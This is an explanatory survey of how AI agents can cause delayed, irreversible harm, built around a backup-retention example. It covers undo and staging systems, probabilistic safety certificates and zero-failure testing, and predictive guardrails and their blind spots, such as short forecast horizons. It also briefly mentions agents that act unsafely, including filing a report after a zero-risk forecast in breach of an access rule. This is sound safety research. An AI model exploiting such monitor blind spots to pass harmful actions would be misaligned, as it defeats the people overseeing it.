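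The other option is to delete an old copy only after another copy has passed a test restore. This doesn't require an estimate of the delay, but the test must be able to detect the damage. A checksum can confirm that a file hasn't changed since the last backup, but a file that was already damaged by then will still pass.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the others.

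Restoring old data can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later work in all eight cases. Merging the versions kept that work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a human to decide in the four where they were on the same line. After 200 days, people may have done a lot of work based on the damaged version, so a company needs to be able to restore the affected records individually.

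### Undo, staging and waiting periods for AI agents

Tools that let AI agents reverse their actions are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that 27 of 435 works include a rollback mechanism of any kind and that the ability to undo effects on outside systems is rarer still. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary task success and exposes problems such as agents repeating an action when the confirmation of the first attempt gets lost.

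Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are irreversible, such as deleting unique data without a backup. They prove that once an irreversible action conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. This follows directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that a better tool might prevent such a loss, while a better model can't repair it. When users changed their minds during a task, the paper's method of undoing work back to the earliest conflict matched the quality of a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

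The change to backup retention can be undone exactly until day 6 but not from day 7, so a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible" doesn't fit it. Waghmare and Sufi's record for each tool can include a time limit for undoing its effects, but their experiments did not test what happens when retained data expires. They rated 536 tools that agents can call and labelled 115 as irreversible. These ratings are drafts, and only 75 of the 148 ratings given by a reviewer working with AI suggestions matched them exactly.

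They also replayed recorded agent runs to see when a filter based on the ratings would have asked for approval. It would have stopped all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. But it would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, and people who get that many requests may stop reading them carefully.

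*Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that takes a snapshot before it overwrites files, deletes them or changes a configuration. A snapshot of the retention setting alone would not have helped after day 7, because it would not have contained the records. According to *POLAR* (2026), another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of executed actions that an undo agent can reverse. *POLAR* itself scores how reversible an action is before the agent takes it.

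*Staged commitment* delays the effects instead. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's local changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. It intercepted the harmful effects in all 45 risky test workflows, whereas existing kinds of defence caught 14. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions until the rest of a task has succeeded. In an email test, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, it completed 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most alternatives. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, but can't recall an email that has already been sent.

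These systems usually decide whether to commit a change at the end of a task, which is too early for the backup example. The agent finishes on day 0, its change looks valid, and the system commits it. To help, the final check would have to come just before the purge on day 7 and test the remaining copy.

*Right to History* (2026) describes a hold that could do this. Certain actions wait for a person's approval while the agent can carry on with other work, and if a time limit expires, the system treats the action as rejected. A waiting period protects against inattention only if its default is to preserve what can't be replaced. Applied to the purge, this rule would keep the copy if nobody responded, whereas the backup system in the example deletes it unless someone intervenes.

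### What cannot be undone

Recoverability can't serve as the invariant for every kind of harm. Deleting a leaked message doesn't make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored copy.

Physical changes can also be permanent. Nobody can restore a demolished wall, though they may be able to build a similar one. Mohammadi and colleagues hold physical actions for the same check as emails and money transfers.

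Other people's reliance on a mistake is easier to overlook. Suppose a lender uses the company's damaged records to refuse a loan on day 50, and the applicant therefore loses a house purchase. The company can't undo that loss by restoring the correct records on day 207. Mohammadi and colleagues note a similar limit in their system, where outsiders can see a reversible change before the system cancels it.

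For actions like these, a waiting period helps only if it comes before the effect leaves the company's control. Whoever approves the action at the end of that period still has to judge what it will cause.

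## Bounding the probability of a late failure

When no controller can rule out failure, a company may still be able to show that failure is unlikely. It then has to say by what date, because small risks add up. If an archive has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing records for good on any day, independently of other days, the probability of a loss within T days is

1 − 0.9999^T.

This is 2.0% by day 207, 3.6% after one year and 31% after ten, and it approaches 100% as T grows.

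*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in controllers. If random noise has no upper limit, the system always has some chance of leaving the safe region in the next instant. Even if a controller keeps each of these chances tiny, the probability of staying safe in the long run can be low. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) notes that engineers therefore usually state such probabilities for a finite horizon.

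### When small risks don't add up to certainty

Failure is not certain if the daily risk falls fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls by 1% every day. The risks for all future days then add up to 0.01, so the chance of ever failing is at most 1%. A risk of 0.01/t on day t also falls towards zero, but so slowly that failure is still certain in the long run, with an 8% chance of it within ten years. A company that relies on falling risk needs a reason to expect it, since risk can rise as disks wear out and the people who remember a changed setting leave.

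*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) handles some systems of this kind by reducing the unbounded-time problem to a finite-horizon one, so the detailed analysis only has to cover the period before a cutoff.

Failure is also not certain if the system can reach a permanently safe state. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of loss and a 1 in 100 chance that someone notices the damage and makes a copy that can never be lost. The chance that the loss comes first is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1%.

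*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that a system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that it leaves with probability zero once inside. The proof starts from a state with the highest chance, m, of staying safe forever. The average chance over the possible next states must also be m. Since no state has a higher chance, the next state must, with probability one, have a chance of exactly m. The states with chance m therefore form a set that the system leaves with probability zero. The proof doesn't apply to the example of falling risk, which has no best state because each day is slightly safer than the one before.

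No real storage medium is free of risk forever, and a company can rarely show that its risks will keep falling. It can still bound the probability that a failure will occur by a chosen date.

### Certificates for a fixed period

An exact failure probability requires a calculation over all states. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains how a *barrier certificate* provides an upper bound without that calculation. The analyst looks for a function B of the state that meets four conditions:

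- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in the failure set.
- B is at most B₀ in the starting state.
- From any state outside the failure set, the average value of B rises by at most c in one step.

The bound is then

P(failure by step T) ≤ B₀ + c·T.

To see why, stop each run when it fails or at step T, whichever comes first. Each step adds at most c to the average of B, so the average at the stopping point is at most B₀ + cT. B is at least 1 in every failed run and never negative, so the share of failed runs can't exceed this average.

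*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) proves this bound and a tighter one, 1 − (1 − B₀)(1 − c)^T, which applies when the system tends to pull B back towards zero strongly enough. For the archive with a constant daily risk, setting B to 0 while the records exist and 1 after a loss gives B₀ = 0 and c = 0.0001. The tighter bound then equals the exact probability of loss.

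| Days | Exact probability of a loss | B₀ + cT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 207 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 365 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 3,650 | 31% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

If c is zero, B is a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose average next value never exceeds its present value. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) points out that the bound then holds for all time. But such a B may not give a useful bound. Let b be the value of B while the archive is intact. With a constant daily risk, b must be at least 0.9999b + 0.0001, so b is at least 1 and the bound is 100%. If the archive also has a 1 in 100 daily chance of permanent rescue, b must be at least 0.9899b + 0.0001. It can then be as low as about 0.0099, which gives a bound of about 1%, as before. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that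 all-time guarantees of this kind assume noise that vanishes where the system comes to rest.

In the backup example, the delay can't make a valid certificate for day 207 understate the risk. If the audit date is fixed and nobody reverses the agent's change, failure on day 207 is certain. B must be at least 1 on that day and can rise by at most c per day, so B₀ is at least 1 − 207c. The bound B₀ + 207c is therefore at least 100% for every valid B. A discounted safety value, by contrast, can be positive for months after the purge.

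B is hard to find for complicated systems. Santoyo and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for a polynomial B, and report that higher-degree polynomials usually give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. When the resulting bound is poor, the system may be dangerous or the search may have missed a better B. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) can help distinguish these cases because it also gives upper limits on the probability of staying safe.

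### Keeping a long-term probability from falling

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, developed a certificate that a controller can check from moment to moment. Let F be the probability that the system, from its present state, stays out of the failure set for the next H units of time, and let ε be the risk that the designer accepts. Every action must satisfy

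average rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε)).

This is the barrier condition from the previous section with F − (1 − ε) in place of h, so an action may lower F on average only while F is above 1 − ε. The paper proves that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller meets the condition at every moment, the average of F over all possible histories never falls below 1 − ε. The guarantee covers the probability over the whole period H, even though the controller looks only an instant ahead.

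Before the system runs, the designer must know how it moves and how strong the noise is, and must compute F for every state it might reach. The controller also needs accurate information about the current state. Wang, Jing and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs for each estimate of F in their experiments.

The researchers tested four safety filters on a number that starts at 3 and has to stay above 1, with ε = 0.1 and H = 10, always taking the riskiest action each filter allowed. The new filter kept the average of F close to 0.9, while the other three, which only limit what happens in the next moment, let it fall. In a harder version, the controller lost all influence once the number dropped to 1.5, which is still outside the failure set, and the system then drifted into failure. F fell to zero with the three older filters and stayed near 0.8 with the new one, still below the target of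 0.9. The proof assumes that the system's behaviour changes smoothly from state to state, so the abrupt change at 1.5 may explain the shortfall.

For the archive, H has to be longer than the onset delay. With H = 30 days and a fixed audit date, F is still 1 just after the purge, so the certificate misses the loss, as the 30-day check did. The method also lets the designer measure F up to a fixed date, such as day 207, which avoids this.

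Even if each window has a 90% chance of safety, the overall chance can be much lower. If a system recovers after each failure and the windows are independent, the chance of getting through 21 consecutive windows without a failure is 0.9²¹, or about 11%. If the system can't recover, F stays at zero after a failure whatever the controller does. The condition requires F to rise, so the controller can't meet it and the theorem no longer applies. The method therefore suits systems that can recover from a failure.

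### Learning to avoid failure forever

All these certificates need a model with known probabilities. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate these probabilities, and it can't determine them exactly from any finite amount of experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines what such an agent can guarantee for objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

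A guarantee in their sense means that the learned behaviour comes within a chosen distance of the best possible, with a chosen level of confidence. The number of samples needed may depend on these two choices and on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee this in every environment if and only if the objective is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run has met it. "Keep the records restorable for 207 days" qualifies, but "never lose the records" doesn't, because the records could still be lost after any number of days.

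Their argument uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. Both have a starting state g, a harmless state h and a failure state q, and the agent can never leave h or q. In g the agent chooses between two actions:

| Action taken in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g |
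| Action 2 | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g |

The agent's objective is to avoid ever reaching q. In environment 1, always taking action 1 is certain to succeed, and always taking action 2 is certain to fail eventually. In environment 2 the opposite is true. During training the agent can return to g and try again, but until it sees a move out of g, its data are the same in both environments and it can only guess which one it is in.

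The chance of seeing such a move in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For any N, there is a p small enough to make this chance negligible. To have at most a probability δ of learning the wrong behaviour, the agent needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, this is about 230 samples when p is 1 in 100, 23,000 when p is 1 in 10,000 and 2.3 million when p is 1 in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't tell when it has enough samples. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and found that they needed far more samples as p fell.

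The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in all environments, but an agent may still learn to behave safely in a particular one. Yang and colleagues list several ways to weaken the requirement. One option is to assume a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose every possible transition has at least a 1% chance. If an action is tried 299 times in some state and never leads directly to q, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it can't do so from that state. This assumption is hard to defend for an archive, where the most worrying events are the rare ones. Another option is to assume a known limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

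An algorithm can also return the best bound it can reach with its data, though that bound may be useless. Or the designer can replace "never" with a fixed period, which for the archive means choosing a date when the guarantee ends.

Discounting is another way to make the objective learnable, because it gives late failures little weight. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) considers a safe state with two actions, one harmless and one with a small chance of leading out of it. If a run leaves the safe state after k steps, its discounted score is 1 − γ^k, where 1 is perfect. When the chance of leaving is small enough, both actions score close to 1, so the agent can choose either and still be nearly optimal. At γ = 0.99 with daily steps, an archive that is certain to fail on day 207 still scores 0.88.

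### Checking an agent whose code is known

Even when an agent and its environment are fully known, including all the probabilities, it can be impossible to determine whether a catastrophe will ever happen. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever behaving catastrophically. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Given any program, one can build an agent that runs it, takes a catastrophic action if the program stops, and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent is dangerous would therefore solve the halting problem.

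The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. A company can also restrict what the agent can do. If the agent can change backups only through a tool that blocks removal of the last tested copy, the analyst can prove, without analysing the agent's code, that the agent will never remove that copy through the tool. Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as an option but thinks people are unlikely to do it. His alternatives are to accept statistical guarantees and to rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response.

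With a finite horizon H, the problem becomes decidable. If nothing in the agent or its environment is random, an analyst can run them for H steps and check the result. For agents that involve chance, Nayebi proposes running many simulations, adding random noise to each result to protect privacy, and accepting the agent if the estimated probability of catastrophe is below one quarter. This test can reject agents that often fail, but it can't establish that the probability is small, although Nayebi presents it as a test of whether the probability within H steps is exactly zero. With enough simulations, an agent with a 10% chance of catastrophe would usually pass, because its estimate would be near 0.1.

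The horizon is also short compared with the backup example. Nayebi describes certification as practical for horizons of thousands of tokens (the units of text a language model processes), as in current adversarial tests. At the earlier rate of 1,000 actions a day, day 207 in the backup example is about 200,000 actions away.

### What a test without failures shows

Companies often base their safety arguments on tests instead of a model. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the 95% limit after n runs without a failure is close to 3/n.

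The runs have to resemble real use and be independent. If all 3,000 share one backup system, a single fault in it could affect them all, and the effective number of runs may be closer to one.

The limit of 0.1% also applies only to failures that appear before a run ends. Suppose each of the 3,000 runs repeats the backup example but lasts only 30 days. The test would show no failures, although every run would have failed by day 207 if it had continued. Adding more 30-day runs wouldn't reveal these failures.

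If the risk is the same every day, as it may be for random hardware faults, a tester can instead add up the 90,000 days of operation and conclude that the daily risk is at most 1 in 30,000, or at most 0.7% over 207 days. In the backup example, the risk is zero for 206 days and then 100%, so the first 30 days give no information about day 207.

The tester can improve the test without running it for 207 days, by requesting the records on day 8, which would reveal the loss in all 3,000 runs, or by moving the system clock forward. Both methods work only for delays the tester has already thought of.

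Records from real use usually cover different lengths of time, because some systems started recently and others closed early. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study, calls such cases *censored*. A system last checked on day 30 counts as evidence that it survived until day 30 and as no evidence about later days. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, compares the failures on each day with the number of systems still under observation on that day. The estimated probability of surviving to time t is

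S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure days up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of failures on day i and nᵢ is the number of systems still under observation just before them.

Suppose a company tracks 1,000 archives, 600 of them for 30 days and 400 for 250 days, and 20 of the 400 fail on day 207. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of 2%, but this wrongly counts the 600 as survivors even though tracking of them ended on day 30. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of surviving past day 207 is 1 − 20/400, so the estimated failure rate is 5%.

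The same reasoning applies when there are no failures. If 3,000 archives start but the company follows only 100 of them past day 207, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure by that date is about 3%, not the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 had been followed that long. If the company follows none of them that long, the data give no limit for day 207.

These calculations assume that the reason an observation ended is unrelated to the risk of failure. If customers with damaged archives are more likely to close their accounts, that assumption is false and the calculations underestimate the risk. A separate problem arises if the company replaces its agent every 90 days. It can still follow the archives that an old version changed, but that version will be out of use by the time the company has 207 days of results. Those results apply to the current version only if both versions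 handle backups the same way.

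## Predicting late harm from an AI agent's actions

A company can't wait 207 days to see what each change does, so it may try to predict the result instead. A *predictive guardrail* is a safety filter for an AI agent that uses a learned model to forecast the consequences of a proposed action. A typical one works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as shortening backup retention.
2. A forecasting model, often a second language model, receives the action, the task, the recent history and the safety rules. It returns a risk estimate, the rules it expects the action to break, and an explanation.
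3. A gate compares the estimate with a threshold. It either admits the action or returns it to the agent with the explanation.
4. The agent revises a returned action, and the guardrail checks the new version from the beginning, up to a set number of attempts.

In the backup example, a useful forecast would show that the backup system will delete older copies in a week and that nobody has tested the working copy. The agent could then test the working copy first and find the damage.

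A *direct* forecast estimates the risk at some later step without predicting what happens in between. A *step-by-step* forecast, or rollout, predicts the next state, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. People can check each step of a rollout, but its errors build up. A direct forecast can connect a retention setting to a lost record in one sentence, as an experienced administrator would, but it can also leave out the fact that decides the outcome, such as whether another copy exists.

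### Three guardrails and how far ahead they look

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change looks harmless but breaks other software, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model to predict the next screen and, separately, the action's longer-term effect on the task, including any obstacle that can't be undone. It avoids rollouts because predicted screens drift from real ones. If the risk is too high, the agent receives guidance and rewrites its plan.

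On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the safety rules in 87% of tasks without a guardrail and 99% with SafePred. On WASP, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in web pages, the figure rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. These results used a large existing model as the forecaster. A small model trained on about 1,400 forecasts written by larger models reached 94% on OS-Harm. Its training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so it might do worse elsewhere.

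The evidence about long-term risk is much thinner. The SafePred paper classifies 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term, for example because an action would make later problems harder to detect. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 with a general safety prompt, but completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of the long-term tasks with SafePred, but 35% of 44 isn't a whole number, and the same figure is given for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Subtracting the short-term successes from the overall total leaves 11 completed long-term tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

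*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called VANGUARD to forecast how an agent's run will continue and then judge whether it is safe. Language models invented the tasks and simulated both the agent and its tools, so the researchers could generate dangerous runs without touching real systems. The researchers cut each run at several decision points, which produced 75,180 examples. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what came after it. In training, half of a forecast's reward depended on how well it matched the rest of the simulated run, and half on whether it helped the model choose the right label.

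Across four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe tasks succeeded in an average of 7.1% of cases with VANGUARD and 39.7% without a guardrail. On LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps, the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. Turning the forecasts off at run time raised the average rate on three of the benchmarks from 7.2% to 12.3%. Replacing them with true summaries of what came next lowered the rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so better foresight within a run would add little on these tests.

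VANGUARD did much worse when it saw less of the run. When it saw only the first quarter, the average attack success rate was 28.0%. If an agent changes one setting and then finishes, such a guardrail has no later evidence to use.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written forecast with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the agent's history. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next internal state and derives two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. The researchers first trained it to predict what the agent would observe next, then trained it on labelled hazards from the SafetyDrift benchmark. The target for the second score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before and 0 for anything earlier, which is the same label given to an action that never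 leads to harm.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of unsafe runs before the first hazardous step, on average 3.63 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. Judging by these percentages, there were probably about 27 runs of each kind, so one run could change either figure by almost four points. On three other benchmarks, which mostly test immediate hazards, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift, where it flagged 37% of unsafe runs and 44% of safe ones, no better than guessing. SafePred was designed for computer screens, which may explain part of its poor result.

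| Guardrail | What it forecasts | History it uses |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | the next screen, and the longer-term effect in general terms | the last 7 steps |
| VANGUARD | the rest of the current run, in 3 to 6 sentences | up to 6,000 characters |
| DreamGuard | the next state, with warning labels up to 3 steps before a hazard | a fixed-size summary of the run |

None of these systems measures its horizon in days. Six actions would take a minute for an agent that acts every ten seconds. The harm in the backup example comes almost seven months after the action.

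Where the recordings end matters more than how many steps they contain. A recording that stops on day 0 contains neither the purge nor the request for the records, so a label based on events in that recording would be "safe" for the retention change. A guardrail could still flag the change if its language model had learned elsewhere that shorter retention deletes old backups, but these benchmarks don't measure how often that happens. Chen, Liao and colleagues state that existing benchmarks mainly cover immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms. Their own tests use a judge to check for broken rules, such as storing a password in plain text, and don't track whether harm follows.

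### Whether the forecasts are right and whether agents use them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the forecasts separately from the final safety scores. They tested four agent models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Each agent worked without forecasts, with a forecasting tool it could choose to consult, or with a gate that checked its actions. These are the results for the digital workflows, where both scores run from 0 to 100:

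| Agent model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, optional forecast | Safety, gate | Task completion, no forecast | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four models here by 3 to 10 points, but used 6.3 times as many tokens. In the household tasks, it used about three times as many, and the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

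Forecasts helped less when agents could choose whether to request them. In the digital workflows, agents consulted the forecasting tool in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. One agent consulted the tool before filing a compliance report because filing was irreversible. The tool returned a risk score of zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

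To test the forecasts themselves, Zhao and colleagues gave seven prediction models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether the proposed action and each of the next few would be risky. They asked about the next five actions in the digital workflows and the next two in the household tasks. They measured *risk recall*, the share of risky actions that a model flags. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while overall accuracy stayed fairly high. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 5% are risky, a model that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate and has a recall of zero.

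Neither step-by-step nor direct forecasting was always better. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules, its step-by-step forecasts for the sixth action were more accurate, but its direct forecasts had higher recall.

Unlike predicting late harm, this test required the models to guess what the agent would do next as well as whether it would be risky, and a gate will be able to check those later actions anyway. In the backup example, the agent does nothing more after day 0, and the backup system causes the loss. So a forecaster's score on the test may not show whether it would recognise the danger of the retention change.

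The researchers also corrupted the forecasts before passing them to the agent. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The forecaster may still have contributed to safety, because four of the five kinds of corruption left its risk judgement in place and the gate could still block actions the forecaster considered risky. The result suggests that the explanation wasn't necessary for the safety gain but helped the agent complete tasks.

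The fifth kind reversed the risk judgement as well. Safety rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. Most proposed actions look safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does little breaks few rules. Comparing any guardrail with a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random would show how much of the guardrail's benefit comes from foresight.

In another test, the gate ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judged the actual result. Safety was 84.7 for Qwen3.5-27B, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, because violations still occurred later in the run. The gate would also approve the retention change after such a trial, unless someone moved the copy's clock past day 7 and tried to restore the records.

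### Learning a safety value from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail, ReGuard, on the outcomes of actions rather than on a judge's opinion of them. ReGuard is a small language model that takes a text description of the situation as input and learns a discounted safety value for each possible action. During training, a simulator with access to the true state supplies the safety margin. If the proposed action's value is too low, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

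They tested it on three tasks, two of which share a failure set:

- In a driving task, failure meant hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a filter that could see the true state and 40% for the best untrained language model.
- In a shopping task, failure meant checking out with more than $50 of goods. The agent could remove at most five items first, so it had to choose them with the final total in mind. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did the much larger GPT-4o.
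- In an advice task, the failure set was the same as in driving, but a simulated driver controlled the car. ReGuard's advice raised the success rate from 45% to 64%, or from 26% to 42% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings.

The driving task also provides some of the best evidence for looking more than one step ahead. The researchers trained another monitor to recognise only actions that would cause failure at the next step. Even with a good recovery policy, it barely improved the success rate, because by the time it intervened, recovery was no longer possible.

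ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say is still lacking for many agent tasks. For the archive, that simulator would have to include the purge, the damaged copy and the later request. An analyst with such a model could calculate the exact safety value, as described earlier, but learning would still be useful if the agent had to infer the state from log files and emails.

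### Simulating how advice spreads

An assistant can also cause harm through people who follow its advice, and a simulator that predicts such harm would have to include much of society. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that projects how a model's advice could spread through society over time and uses these projections to improve the model's answers. The paper also presents 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request leads to indirect harm that is hard to foresee. The method improved results on these scenarios by more than 20%, and on existing safety benchmarks it won more than 70% of comparisons with strong alternatives.

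These scores show that the answers improved by the benchmarks' standards, but not that the predicted events would happen. *Beyond Reactive Safety* leaves human feedback on the projected consequences to future work, and people may find a projection plausible even if it is wrong.

Researchers can test such a forecast on past advice whose effects are known. The forecasting model's training data may describe those effects, though, so the test should use events from after that data ends. Researchers could also record dated predictions and wait for the outcomes. They would need a comparison group that didn't receive the advice, since unemployment or illness may rise for other reasons. If the system withholds advice because of a forecast, researchers can't observe whether the advice would have caused the predicted harm.

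Some steps in a predicted chain of events can be checked before the final outcome. Suppose the forecast is that people will follow some advice within a month and that a shortage will result within a year. The first prediction can be checked after a month. An error there is a reason to distrust the rest of the forecast, but a correct first prediction is little evidence that the shortage will happen. The backup example is easier to check, because a company can test the predicted purge on a copy of its system in an afternoon.

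### A bound on the probability of harm

When a single forecast is unreliable, a guardrail can compare several theories about the world and look for a worrying one that the evidence still supports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this idea into a bound. Each theory τ has a plausibility P(τ | D), its probability given the data D so far. It also gives a probability of harm, P(harm | x, τ), for an action and its context x. The *cautious theory* is the one with the largest product

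P(τ | D) · P(harm | x, τ).

They prove that, after enough independent observations from the same source, the true probability of harm is at most the probability the cautious theory gives. The proof assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates and starts with a plausibility above zero.

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most plausible one, so the cautious theory is no more plausible than the true theory. But the product of plausibility and probability of harm is at least as large for the cautious theory as for the true one, so the cautious theory's probability of harm must be at least as high.

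Suppose a company has two theories about its archive. The first, with a plausibility of 90%, is that another good copy exists, so shortening retention carries a 1% risk of harm. The second, with a plausibility of 10%, is that this is the last copy, so the risk is 60%. Multiplying each theory's plausibility by its risk gives 0.009 and 0.06. The bound is the risk under the theory with the larger product, which is 60%, while the average forecast weighted by plausibility is 6.9%. If the plausibilities were 99% and 1%, the products would be 0.0099 and 0.006, and the bound would drop to 1%. That bound would be too low if the second theory were true, because the company wouldn't yet have enough data for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

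The bound covers only what the company has defined as harm. In one of the paper's examples, harm depends on the state immediately after the action. The archive's state just after the retention change is harmless, so the risk under that definition is zero. To include the delayed loss, the company would have to count a loss at any later date as harm, or treat the loss of the last intact copy as harm in itself. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to generate data about harm, which is especially difficult when the harm takes months to appear.

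The candidate theories also have to include how the harm comes about. If every theory assumes that the working copy is intact, none of them predicts the loss on day 207, and even the most cautious one gives a low risk estimate. More data would favour the theories that best predict the observations, which may not be the ones that best predict harm.

Late harm creates a further problem even when the true theory is among those considered. Suppose one theory predicts that a loss is certain on day 207 and another puts the risk at 0.1%, while both predict the same observations until then. After 200 days the data fit both equally well, so their relative plausibility is still what the company assumed at the start. The bound is 100% if the company initially gave the loss theory a probability of 1%, but only 0.1% if that probability was 0.05%. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no two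 theories predict the same distribution of observations. A company could instead use the highest risk given by any theory it takes seriously, but it might then have to block almost every action.

### When a forecast is worth having

Forecasting can help because nobody can list every dangerous setting in advance. A rule that protects the last tested copy works only for data that someone has thought to protect. While an action is still easy to stop, a language model can connect a setting to a loss that no rule mentions. The driving experiment shows that a monitor may leave no time to recover if it waits for immediate danger.

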